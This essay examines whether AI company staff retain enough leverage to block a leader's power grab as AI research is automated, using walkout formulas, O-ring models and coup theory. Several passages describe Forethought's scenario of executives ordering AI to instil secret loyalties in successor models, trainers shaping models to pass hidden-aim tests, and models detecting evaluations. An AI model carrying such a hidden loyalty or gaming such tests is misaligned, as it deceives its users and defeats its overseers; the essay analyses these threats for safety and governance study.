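# The period in which AI company staff build the systems that could replace them

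## Why a leader's need for staff is a check on power

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies rely on a fairly small number of researchers and engineers to develop the most capable AI models. These employees now spend part of their time building AI systems that can do research and engineering. In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* (May 2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote that leading researchers are, for the moment, irreplaceable in training each new model, and some can command pay packages of a billion dollars, but they are also working hard to make themselves obsolete. Some staff say this themselves. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers about how AI was changing their work, and Shibu (2025), in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, quoted one engineer on coming to work to "put myself out of a job".

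Being hard to replace gives the staff leverage as well as high pay. Leverage here is their ability to hurt the company's leaders by withdrawing work, leaving or speaking out. Lovely thinks this leverage is near its peak. It would matter most in a power grab, meaning an attempt by the leaders to take illegitimate control of the company, a state or more.

Staff become dispensable once the leaders could do what they want even if all the staff left at once. A company can usually survive the loss of any one engineer, but it could still collapse if they all went. Staff may keep their jobs long after they become dispensable. The transition window is the period before staff become dispensable, when their work is visibly being automated but the leaders still cannot do without them.

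### Why seizing power has taken many people

The idea that subordinates can restrain a leader comes from politics. In an August 2025 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought distinguished two kinds of coup. In a military coup, senior officers send units to occupy important buildings and announce that the old government has fallen. In an executive coup, a head of state removes the checks on their power one by one, filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists. Davidson's main example is Venezuela.

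Both kinds of power grab need many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to obey and officials have to carry out policies, so the leader has to offer them a justification they can accept, which rules out the most brazen moves. Refusal can even undo a coup that has succeeded. Davidson mentions Ghana, where a military regime handed power back after discontent had spread through much of society.

A coup can succeed even when most of the people helping to carry it out dislike it. Davidson relies on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains military coups through what soldiers expect of one another. Nobody wants to fight fellow soldiers, so each tries to end up on the winning side, and the plotters try to make their victory look settled. They may take the radio station, or call the generals together, declare that everyone present has agreed, and wait while no one objects. In Davidson's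 example, a tenth of an army can prevail over a majority that privately supports the old government, as long as its members do not know how the others feel.

If Singh is right, a leader's need for helpers protects a country only when the helpers expect one another to refuse. There is no obvious reason a company's staff would be different.

Companies have rarely tried to seize a state. Davidson knew of fruit companies that had arranged coups in poor countries, but of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to take power. He gave two reasons why arms manufacturers hadn't. Weapons need soldiers to operate them, and those soldiers answer to the military. A country also buys from several suppliers, which would have to conspire. Davidson thinks AI could weaken both obstacles, because autonomous weapons need no soldiers and because one or two AI companies might supply the systems that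 run all of them.

### How AI could take the helpers' place

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, generalizes these observations. It argues that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society, and that AI systems able to do all of those jobs would end this reliance. A leader has to keep earning the loyalty of human subordinates, whereas developers could train an AI workforce to be loyal to a single person. Strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force because AI could fill the empty posts. The new ruler could later discard even the allies who had helped them take power.

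For an AI company the report describes a sequence:

1. A chief executive replaces employees with AI systems that follow instructions.
2. The executive orders those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal, so that it appears to serve its users while advancing the executive's interests.
3. Each generation builds the same loyalty into its successor.
4. Governments and armed forces eventually adopt the systems, and at that point the hidden loyalty can decide who holds power.

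Forethought judged that in early 2025, inserting a secret loyalty into a prominent model took so much technical work that doing it unnoticed would be very difficult. The people who do that work are the safeguard, because once AI systems do it instead, an executive's order to insert a secret loyalty may not reach anyone who could notice it, let alone refuse.

In one of the report's invented scenarios, a company builds a system to replace its senior engineers. Some of the engineers ask for ethical limits beyond a rule against breaking the law, but management refuses, saying the limits would hurt productivity. The finished system will carry out any legal instruction, including some that could later enable a coup. A scenario is not evidence, but this one shows how the first step could look like an ordinary argument about a product.

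Forethought's argument applies only if AI surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, a level the report describes as far beyond the systems of its day. Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at roughly 10% and called the number "very made up". He also saw serious technical obstacles for a company attempting one. Someone with better tests might find the hidden loyalty years later in a stored copy of the model, and the company might not manage to control the hundreds of different AI systems a military would run. These obstacles mostly concern the last step of the sequence, though. A leader who wants only to be free of the staff could do so by automating the company's own work, without a robot army.

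### Whose work the automation would cover

Automation of AI research means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produces the next AI systems. How far it has gone is disputed, but the companies are openly pursuing it. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). An intern works for somebody, so even by OpenAI's description this is some way short of making the staff dispensable.

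The leader of an AI company depends on several kinds of staff. Researchers propose new methods and run experiments, and engineers write the code that trains the models. Infrastructure staff keep the computing clusters running, which at the largest companies contain tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Security staff control who can copy or alter a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Evaluators test what a model can do and whether it conceals its aims.

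These people could resist a power grab in different ways. If researchers, engineers or infrastructure staff stopped work, the next model would be delayed or never built. Security staff and evaluators have less power to delay a model but are more likely to discover that something is wrong with it. Davidson thought that the people who do the final rounds of training, which shape a model's personality and goals, would be best placed to insert a secret loyalty. The people who test for hidden aims would be best placed to catch it, unless the trainers could read the tests and train the model to pass them. So the order in which a company automates its teams may matter as much as how much it automates overall. A company that automated evaluation early could lose much of its ability to detect a secret loyalty while it still needed all its researchers.

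*The main impact from automated AI production concentration*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, extends the list to deployment engineers, account managers and lawyers because they know people outside the company. Replacing a researcher removes someone who might have told former colleagues, friends or journalists that something was wrong.

### The argument that staff would stop a power grab

Some observers find leaders' present dependence on staff reassuring. Brookings' *Researchers United*, an early 2025 commentary by a venture capitalist, argues that AI researchers have more power than their chief executives, mostly because they are scarce, and calls them "society's first line of defense and its last". An AI technologist had told the investor that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number has grown since, but training a replacement can still take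 years of doctoral work.

Scarcity alone does not stop anyone from seizing power. A complete argument needs five premises:

1. Leaders need staff to build the automation.
2. Staff can tell when the automation would make them dispensable.
3. Enough of the staff would object to a power grab.
4. Those who object can act together.
5. They can do so in time, while the leaders still need them.

If all five hold, staff would stop any power grab that leaders prepared during the transition window. They might never have to strike, because a leader who expected a walkout would have good reason not to attempt a power grab.

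*The main impact from automated AI production concentration* estimates that, without automation, perhaps dozens or hundreds of people have reasonable oversight of each major release, and several people see even a small change. Davidson argued that if a company told its whole staff about a coup and asked them to keep quiet, the request would backfire, because AI researchers belong to a wider society and talk about remarkable things. The Brookings commentary adds that employees have less incentive than executives to maximise the company's stock value whatever the consequences, and may be more willing to make sacrifices for their values. AI staff have protested and signed open letters before, with mixed results.

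The same commentary concedes that perhaps no single employee could stop a release, that leaders control the budgets, and that people who resign are replaced. The argument therefore depends on the fourth premise, because staff have leverage only when many leave in protest at once.

### The argument that the leverage goes first

The opposing claim is that automation arrives in small, ordinary-looking steps, so staff lose their leverage before they use it. This claim is strongest when made without assuming a plot.

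*The main impact from automated AI production concentration* gives the business reasons for replacing staff with AI. Software experts cost far more than AI systems that can do the same work. Past a certain point, people may also slow the work down, as a human adviser would now hinder a chess program. A company could keep its staff on out of loyalty or caution, but it would risk losing to a competitor that did not, and its shareholders might call the decision irresponsible. It could also sideline staff without dismissing them, by moving the important work elsewhere.

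Two other posts from the same circle of writers propose the same mechanism. *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* describes power concentrating through reasonable decisions by well-meaning people under normal economic incentives. *AI safety has 12 months left* predicts that companies will stop appeasing their researchers once productivity comes from capital instead of labour. All three are essays with little measurement behind them, and *The main impact from automated AI production concentration* calls the outlook "very unclear". It says automation could bring more people into the work for a while by making each of them more productive, but doubts that this would last long in frontier research.

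*Extreme power concentration*, another LessWrong post, argues that leaders do not have to listen to people whose labour they do not need. Suppose a company lets an AI system run its routine experiments, and a few months later a team leaves two vacancies unfilled. Then AI takes over most code review because there is more code than people can read. After an attempted theft, the company restricts its strongest model to a handful of senior staff. Each decision has an honest reason, and an engineer who called for a strike over any one of them would puzzle most colleagues. Yet by the end, a strike might achieve very little.

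According to the Forethought report, leaders might only think of seizing power once they see a clear opportunity, which makes the objection even harder to answer. If so, they could decide to seize power after the staff have become dispensable, and there would be no power grab for anyone to object to during the window. All five premises could then be true without preventing the power grab, because their conclusion covers only one that leaders prepare while they still need their staff. The report recommends that employees keep some influence over AI development even after AI systems could replace them.

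Davidson urges employees to decide in advance what would make them blow the whistle, such as a company becoming less open about whose interests its models serve. Deciding beforehand can give an employee a reason to act on a gradual step that would otherwise seem unremarkable. Other employees, however, may have chosen different thresholds.

The gradual-steps claim mainly challenges the second and fifth premises, recognition and timing. It could hold even if leaders need their staff today and most of the staff would be appalled by a power grab. The premises can also fail separately, for unrelated reasons. Staff might see what is coming but each wait for the others to act. They might be able to organise a walkout within days but never agree on when to hold it. Or the leaders might need only a small group who happen to be loyal, so everyone else's objections would count for little.

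The argument fails if any one of its five premises is false, so it is less secure than any single premise. If each premise had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true would be about 33% (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The 80% is illustrative, and independence is unrealistic because staff who recognise the change early also have longer to organise.

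## What leverage staff have, and how partial automation changes it

Staff can stop a power grab only if leaders need them, and that need is hard to measure from outside the company. Pay, headcount and output per engineer are easier to measure, but all of them can rise while staff lose leverage.

Pay depends heavily on what rivals would offer. Standout researchers receive $5 million or more a year, according to Brookings. One of them might earn that much because a competitor has offered the same, but her employer might be able to cover her work within a month. If only three people can repair a cluster's cooling system, a technician on an ordinary salary could do more damage by staying at home.

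High pay may even shorten the time that staff have leverage. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) model economies in which some workers earn rents, meaning wages above what they could get elsewhere, and these rents distort firms' decisions about what to automate. A company that automates a task saves the whole wage, including the rent, so it has the strongest incentive to automate tasks where workers earn the largest rents.

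The leverage staff have depends on what the company can produce without them. Headcount is a poor guide to this, since a company of 3,000 might carry on after losing most of its people, while a company of 200 might not survive losing 20. Productivity is also misleading. An engineer who writes five times as much code with an AI assistant may have gained little leverage, because the company keeps the assistant when she leaves, and a colleague using it may do almost as well.

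Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, compared American wages with an index of how automatable each job was. He concluded that the threat of automation lowers pay even where firms have not adopted the technology, and that it lowers pay more in labour markets with more union members. A possible explanation comes from the economic model in *Robots or Workers*, in which a firm that could automate has an alternative to reaching a deal with its workers and therefore has more bargaining power over wages.

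A company can hold out more easily in a wage negotiation than in a walkout, though. A believable plan to automate next year may hold wages down this year, but the company would still need staff to keep a training cluster running next week. So staff could lose bargaining power over pay while keeping considerable leverage to resist a power grab. They could also be paid very well and have little of that leverage, since the huge offers to AI researchers may only mean that several companies are bidding for the same people.

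### Stopping work and doing harm

Staff can hurt leaders by withholding work the leaders need, or by joining a rival, disclosing what they know or going to court. An engineer whose work AI has taken over can no longer hurt them much by stopping work, but may still know something the leaders would hate to see published.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) applies a similar distinction to humanity and a very capable AI. In its model, an AI that cares nothing for people would keep a share θ of its output if they stopped cooperating, so their cooperation is worth the remaining 1 − θ. People can also harm the AI if bargaining fails, and γ is the size of that harm as a share of the most the AI could produce. The AI will leave people as well off as they were before AI only if 1 − θ + γ is larger than the share of resources they need for that. If θ is 0.9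 and γ is 0.05, for example, the AI will give up at most 15% of the resources to reach a deal, which is too little if people need 20%. If they need 10%, a deal that gives them enough is possible, but an AI with enough bargaining power could still hold them to less.

Applying this to leaders and staff is an analogy. Mohseni allows for AI that remains a tool, in which case people bargain with whoever controls it, much as staff would with a chief executive who has an AI workforce. But engineers can take jobs elsewhere, and in a power grab they would want a veto more than a share of resources. The analogy is useful because leaders' dependence on staff and staff's power to do harm both add to staff's leverage, and the two can decline at different speeds.

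Technology workers have long left their employers for rivals. Brookings mentions the eight employees who left Shockley Semiconductor in 1957 to found Fairchild Semiconductor, the people who quit OpenAI to found Anthropic, and others who quit later to found Safe Superintelligence. When employees leave this way, their old employer loses their work and a competitor gains it.

Anthropic acknowledged both kinds of exposure when it filed to sell shares to the public in 2026. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reported that the listed risks include failing to retain key staff. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that they also include insiders with access to the company's systems, and employees whom outsiders might press for sensitive data. An expert on such offerings told CBS that companies going public routinely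 list nearly everything that could go wrong. The filing is therefore weak evidence of how large either risk is.

Mohseni assumes that the harm people can do shrinks relative to what the AI produces. This seems right about staff who leave a company. If AI systems do most of the research, an engineer who moves to a rival takes less with her, and the rival may already have similar systems. The assumption seems less right about disclosure. One person with the right documents could expose a secret loyalty in a model, and the damage would probably grow with the number of governments and businesses using the model.

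Disclosure works only if the staff member still has access to the secret, which a company can restrict long before it stops needing her work. Someone outside must also be able to act on what she reveals. A court or legislature could stop a power grab that was still being prepared, but might be able to do very little once it had succeeded.

### What a walkout would cost

A simple formula gives a rough measure of the leverage that comes from stopping work:

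**Loss from a walkout = V × (1 − q) × T**

V is the value of a month's output, q is the share of output that continues without the strikers, and T is the number of months the company needs to replace them. If V is 100 and, early in the transition window, a fifth of output would continue and replacement would take a year, the loss is 100 × 0.8 × 12 = 960. If AI later keeps nine tenths of output going and replacement takes a month, the loss is 100 × 0.1 × 1 = 10. These numbers and those in the table are invented.

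| | Replacement takes 12 months | Replacement takes 1 month |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of output continues | 960 | 80 |
| 90% of output continues | 120 | 10 |

Leverage fell by a factor of 96 between the two cases. The rise in q, the share of the work AI can do, accounts for a factor of 8, and the shorter replacement time accounts for a factor of 12. With these numbers, a company would gain slightly more from learning to replace its staff quickly than from automating more of their work, though people discussing automation mostly talk about the latter. Some ways of replacing staff faster don't involve AI, such as documenting everything or training two people for every job.

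AI also limits T. Training a researcher may take years, but if an AI system will be able to do her work in three months, the company only has to hold out for three months. This limit may not hold if the strikers are the people building that system. That is the argument for a research strike, in which staff withhold work that would improve a core model but continue with minor tasks. The strike slows the company's progress and keeps T from shrinking while the dispute lasts.

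V will change too. Suppose AI makes the company ten times as productive, so that V is 1,000, while q has risen to 0.9 and T is still 12. A walkout would now lose the company 1,200, up from 960 at the start. Measured in months of output, though, the loss has dropped from 9.6 to 1.2. Staff asking for a raise would care about the 1,200, but a leader weighing a power grab would probably care more about the delay, because it gives other people time to react.

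The formula's result also depends on which output is counted. If every researcher at an AI company left tomorrow, the existing model would go on answering customers' questions, perhaps for months, while work on the next model would stop almost at once. A leader whose plan needs only the existing model would lose little, but one who needs later models would lose a great deal. That loss would be larger than the formula suggests if a rival took the lead in the meantime and kept it. Anthropic seems to need later models. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the company's share filing as describing a core business plan of having AI improve AI, and as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

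### When every task is essential

Automation raises q proportionally only if the tasks can substitute for one another. A company with half its tasks automated could then keep half its output going through a walkout.

The economist Michael Kremer studied the opposite case. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, took the name from the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made one kind, the O-rings, malfunction. In his model production consists of many tasks, and each worker's skill is the share of the product's value that survives his or her work. The shares multiply. With ten tasks, output is proportional to

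s₁ × s₂ × … × s₁₀

where each s lies between 0 and 1. If any one of them is zero, output is zero, however good the others are. Kremer also assumed that quantity cannot make up for quality within a production chain, so a restaurant cannot replace one good chef with two mediocre ones.

A weak-link task, in this sense, is one without which the whole output fails. Suppose a company has ten such tasks and automates them one at a time, with AI doing each as well as people did. After nine, a walkout by the people doing the tenth still stops everything. Compare a company whose ten tasks each add a tenth of the output independently, as ten separate sales offices might:

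| Tasks automated | Monthly loss from a walkout, tasks independent | Monthly loss from a walkout, every task essential |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 50 | 100 |
| 9 | 10 | 100 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column, staff can see their leverage decline and decide when to use what is left. In the right-hand column, leverage stays at its maximum until the last task is automated, then falls to zero. An employee in that situation who judged her leverage by the share of work automated would underestimate it when nine of the ten tasks were automated, and would get no warning that she would lose it all with the tenth.

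The table makes the drop look more abrupt than it would be, because during a walkout the company could let AI attempt the tenth task badly. If AI did that task 60% as well as people, output would fall to 60%. But because output is the product of performance on every task, small improvements in AI can also have large effects. If staff walked out of all ten tasks and AI did each one 90% as well as they did, output would fall to 35% (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). At 99% per task, it would fall only to 90%. So an improvement of nine percentage points, which might look like routine progress on a benchmark, would remove most of the staff's leverage.

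Until that happens, partial automation can make the remaining people more important. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds a worker with a fixed amount of time to Kremer's model, in which task qualities multiply. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better. Someone who spent four hours a week on each of ten tasks could eventually spend all forty on the last one. The paper finds that labour income can rise under partial automation, because the remaining bottlenecks become more valuable.

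In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a business audience a hopeful view of partial automation, saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, replies that the outcome depends on which 10% is left. He draws on work by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, who ask whether automation removes the expert or the inexpert parts of an occupation. When automation takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the difficult cases remain and fewer people qualify for the job. Many more people would qualify if it took over the difficult cases instead.

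Autor and Thompson's question is about T in the walkout formula. If an AI company were 90% automated, the time needed to replace its remaining staff would depend on which tasks they still did. If AI had taken over routine coding and people still judged which experiments were worth running, replacing those people could take years. If AI made that judgement and people were left approving its requests for computing time, the company could replace them within days.

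### How the last human task could go

Two recent models suggest that staff who hold an essential task could lose it before AI does it better than they do, or lose it all at once.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats production as a sequence of required steps. A firm can have people do a step by hand, have them do it with AI's help, or include it in a "chain" of neighbouring steps that AI carries out from beginning to end. The cheapest arrangement sometimes gives AI a step that people do better, because AI already does the steps on either side. An engineer who reviews experiments between two automated stages might be in this position. Her review is better than the AI's, but the work has to wait each time for her to read it. The paper also finds that, in existing data, AI is more likely to carry out a step when it carries out the neighbouring ones.

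Gans and Goldfarb also conclude that firms may adopt automation in bundles even when the technology improves smoothly, because automating one task changes how much the firm would gain by automating the others. A company could leave four tasks with people for a year and then automate all four in one reorganisation.

People may also keep doing work that AI could already do. In the model in *Workflows and Automation*, doing one task makes a worker better at related tasks. Workers therefore keep some automatable tasks to stay good at the rest, and automating the first few tasks in a cluster changes output very little. The gains come when the firm automates the remaining tasks. An AI researcher might still write some of her own training code to keep her sense of what can go wrong.

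Staff leverage in a walkout depends on what the company could do without them. Leaders normally choose the cheapest or best arrangement, but in an emergency they would accept a worse one. Staff gain no leverage from a task they perform every day if AI could do it tolerably well tomorrow, so the current division of labour can make their position look stronger than it is.

Kremer's assumption that quantity cannot replace quality is the most doubtful part of applying his model to AI. A company can run an AI system thirty times and keep the best result, whereas a restaurant can't hire thirty bad cooks and serve the one good dish. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success and the company can reliably recognise a success, thirty attempts will produce at least one about 96% of the time. This should work for code that can be checked with tests. It works badly for deciding whether a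 research direction is promising or whether a model is hiding its aims, because good answers to those questions are hard to recognise. If this is right, people will probably remain essential longest in the work that is hardest to check.

AI companies have tasks of both kinds, and nobody seems to have measured the mix. Staff leverage will therefore probably decline in a pattern between the table's two columns, with long flat stretches and occasional drops. Whether the decline takes months or many years depends on how quickly AI improves at the hardest tasks.

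### Fewer people to refuse, and fewer to win over

As automation proceeds, the group of staff that leaders cannot do without will probably shrink. This is often thought to help those still in it, because each matters more and fewer have to agree before a refusal takes effect, but it can also help the leaders.

The group's leverage depends largely on whether its members can do one another's work. Suppose any one of five people could keep the system running. A walkout then works only if all five join. If each has a 50% chance of joining and they decide independently, the chance that all five join is about 3%. With two people it is 25%, so in this case a smaller group helps those who want to refuse to work.

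Now suppose every member does something nobody else can do, so a single refusal stops the work. If each member has a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one of fifty will refuse is over 99%. With five members it drops to 41%. The leaders therefore benefit from every reduction in the group's size, and they benefit further if they can choose who stays. If they keep five people picked for their loyalty, each with a 2% chance of refusing, the chance of at least one refusal is only about 10%.

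Real colleagues influence one another, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect. They do suggest that staff are best placed when there are many separate essential tasks, each belonging to a different person, an arrangement that automating AI research removes.

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) presents a theory of how leaders treat the people they cannot do without. It distinguishes the selectorate, which is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, from the winning coalition, which is the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In this theory, a leader with a large winning coalition has to emphasise good public policy, while a leader with a small one turns to providing private goods to its members.

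Part of the reason is that as the group of essential staff shrinks, buying their consent becomes cheaper relative to earning it. Suppose an AI company has $1 billion a year to spend on keeping these people content. Divided among 2,000 of them, that is $500,000 each, which may not be enough to make someone ignore a serious objection. Divided among 20, it is $50 million each. The company could instead earn their consent with something that protects everyone, such as independent checks for secret loyalties, but the cost of that hardly depends on how many people it is trying to satisfy.

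Staff leverage also depends on how many possible replacements there are. A courtier whom the king could replace with any of a thousand others has good reason to stay loyal. AI researchers are scarce, so they can demand a lot, though they could as easily ask for shares and promotions as for safeguards. Each improvement in AI adds possible replacements, which should make the remaining staff willing to accept less and more anxious to keep their jobs.

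The theory fits an AI company imperfectly because staff don't usually choose the leader. thezvi expects Anthropic's founders to keep control for a long time through a special class of share. The essential staff are a winning coalition only in the sense that the leader's plans fail without them.

The evidence for the theory in politics is also contested. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, found that districts with smaller winning coalitions received more private goods, such as maize vouchers, while districts with larger ones had better access to health care and electricity. They counted road construction as a private good, and classifications like this could greatly affect the findings. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, argued that the statistical method in a 2003 book by the theory's originators biased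 its results by omitting relevant variables. The claim that a leader can pay off twenty people more easily than two thousand does not depend on these results, but claims about how often leaders succeed might.

A small essential group may also have different interests from its former colleagues. In one of Mohseni's examples, the few people who control what the AI depends on stay better off than before AI until it is almost independent, while everyone else needs the AI's goodwill much earlier. Everyone else's situation then depends partly on how those few treat them. The last twenty essential people at an AI company would have the most power to stop a power grab, and its leaders could also offer them the most.

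### Whether only a hundred people can build a frontier model

The Brookings commentary's estimate of perhaps 100 people would, if accurate, seem to give a very small group enormous leverage. But the estimate rests on one unnamed technologist's remark, with no list of names and no explanation of what someone would have to know to be included.

Even an accurate count would be a weaker measure of leverage than it appears. It mainly helps estimate T, the time needed to find replacements. It doesn't show how much of the work would continue without these people, including whether colleagues who have never directed a whole training run could manage one together using the code and notes left behind. Brookings also says that creating anything new takes many people, so the people a company depends on must include many who could not build a model by themselves.

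The hundred would not all work for the same leader, either. Brookings names eight companies where such people work, which would be about a dozen each if they were evenly spread. A chief executive who lost that dozen could try to hire from the other 88. Mohseni finds that when several identical groups can supply the same thing, each gets only what it would have had without a deal, however badly the buyer needs it, unless a coalition controls the supply jointly. The hundred experts could stop frontier development for a while if they all refused together, but if they refused only company by company, they might do little more than raise one another's salaries.

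OpenAI lost the group that founded Anthropic, who knew how to build a leading model, and went on to build more of them. This shows that a company can recover from losing some of the few people in the world with that knowledge. But the group left over several months, which gave OpenAI time to adjust, so its recovery is weak evidence of what would happen if everyone with the same knowledge left suddenly.

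The estimate is most useful for showing how few people a leader might have to win over. If a company has only a dozen experts, its chief executive could know each of them personally and pay them whatever they ask.

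## When the window opens and when it closes

A chief executive who depends on a dozen experts might depend on them for ten more years or only until next summer. People who try to work out how long often confuse three dates:

1. The capability date, when AI can do the work.
2. The handover date, when the company has reorganised so that AI does the work.
3. The survival date, when the company could get through a mass walkout.

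The transition window closes only on the survival date. Until then, staff can stop the leaders by leaving, no matter how much of the daily work AI has taken over.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) includes a small example of staff handing work over to AI. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, which the company links to coding agents that are good at this kind of troubleshooting. One team stopped holding the sessions and worked on other improvements. But nobody knows what would happen if that team quit. The agents may cope only because the team keeps the underlying systems in good order.

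The handover and survival dates can come in either order. A company might keep 500 engineers whom it could manage without in an emergency. Another might hand nearly everything to agents but still rely on a few people to step in when the agents fail, and a walkout would remove those people. At OpenAI, over half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours required someone to intervene at least once.

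The amount of work that agents do is therefore a poor guide to the survival date. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that this ratio measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The ratio is better evidence that the window has opened. Before June, the agents' total running time was below the staff's total working time. It has since risen above it, a change that people inside the company could hardly miss. People at OpenAI still set research priorities and decided whether to scale, pause or release a system.

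### The walkout test

One question gets at the survival date: would frontier training continue for six months if most of the technical staff left tomorrow?

Frontier training here means work on a model more capable than the company's best. A training run that staff had already launched might continue for weeks without them, but to pass the test, the company would also have to repair crashed runs, judge the results and start the next run. The departure has to be sudden, because a company with a year's warning could train replacements. Six months is arbitrary, but long enough for work already under way to end and for a board, a government or a rival to react. If a company would pass, its staff are probably dispensable even to a leader who needs better models.

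No outsider can run this test. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has probably come as close as anyone. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They saw scores for unreleased models and interviewed staff. But METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mother Jones also reports that the companies decide how much access such groups get. And METR was estimating how much AI speeds up a company that still has its staff, not how the company would do without them.

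Insiders may not do much better. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it too. People often don't know how much they do until someone else has to do it. A drill in which a chief executive sent one team on leave for two weeks would be an imperfect test, because the other teams would still be at work and the company could call the absent team if something went badly wrong. Two weeks would also be too short to reveal slow problems, such as an evaluation that no longer measures anything useful. Only a real walkout would show how much the company still needed its staff, and by then it would be too late to choose a better moment.

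OpenAI has asked its staff a similar-sounding question. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up with the same title as the original, reported a survey on what researchers would trade to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. That is a large share, but respondents may have been thinking of the colleagues they would miss least, and they presumably assumed they would keep their own places on the team.

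The indirect evidence suggests that Anthropic would have failed the walkout test in October 2026. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR also saw "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

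### Which staff lose their leverage first

A company could do without some teams long before others. OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. If these figures are a guide, the people who monitor training runs will lose their leverage well before those who write the serving code.

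A 79% success rate is still far from enough to replace staff. If a training run needed five monitoring tasks in a row to succeed, each with an independent 79% chance, all five would succeed about 31% of the time (0.79⁵ ≈ 0.31). At present, staff can catch the failures. OpenAI also warned that agents' success rates may have risen partly because researchers changed which tasks they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

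Infobae also reported that OpenAI's pre-training researchers, who work on the first stage of building a model, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers in post-training, which shapes the model's behaviour, and in safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These are a few people's recollections about two models. But if pre-training researchers do lose their leverage first, the post-training and safety monitoring researchers, who are best placed to insert or catch a secret loyalty, will be among the last to lose theirs.

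Michael Dempsey expects safety researchers to lose their leverage soon. In *AI safety has 12 months left*, written in early 2026, he argues that a threat to leave works only while demand for talent greatly exceeds supply. He guesses that safety talent will stay scarce for another 12 to 18 months rather than 24 to 36, so the scarcity would end in 2027. To explain why, he imagines AI that can do 40% of a junior safety researcher's work, with that share rising by double digits every year.

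That example doesn't produce his estimate. At ten percentage points a year, AI would need six years to go from 40% to 100% of the work, and even at twenty points it would need three. Scarcity could end before AI does all the work, but Dempsey doesn't say at what share. He also argues that safety research is among the hardest work to automate, partly because models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested. This and his estimate can both be true if companies come to want less safety work, and he expects investors to treat it as a cost. Being the only ones who can do a job gives people no leverage over a leader who is willing to leave it undone.

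Some readers replied that safety researchers never had any leverage. One suggested that companies may fund safety work mainly to please star capabilities researchers, the people who make models more powerful. On this view, the balance of power shifts only when AI replaces those researchers, and by then it is too late. Another reader flatly disagreed that safety researchers are powerless.

The sceptics are probably right that a walkout by safety researchers alone might not delay the next model much, but they overlook disclosure. Dempsey himself notes that many AI researchers outside the safety teams care about safety and can leave over it. Safety staff therefore get some of their leverage from star researchers, and would lose that part when the stars lost their own leverage.

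### How long the window might last

Lovely wrote in May 2026 that AI workers' power was near its peak. There was growing talk at the time that AI could fully automate AI research that year, but he thought it would take longer. Once that happens, he argued, companies will be able to replace their most expensive workers with computer chips. Even if he is right about the peak, staff could keep most of their power for years afterwards.

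He also thought this power was limited even at its height. In his view, AI staff have a lot of influence over whether their employers sign a military contract, but he did not expect them to dissuade those employers from automating human work. If he was right, staff probably can't keep the window open by refusing to build the systems that will close it, and can only use their influence while it lasts.

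Dempsey's twelve months refer to a different deadline, when OpenAI and Anthropic go public and their leaders begin answering to shareholders. He expected this to happen within 6 to 18 months. Going public might make leaders less willing to accommodate their employees, but it wouldn't help the companies train models without those employees.

OpenAI has set March 2028 as its target for building an "automated AI researcher", though companies can miss such targets. Fortune (2026) described this as a system that could set its own research questions, whereas the "intern" announced in September works on well-defined tasks that people give it.

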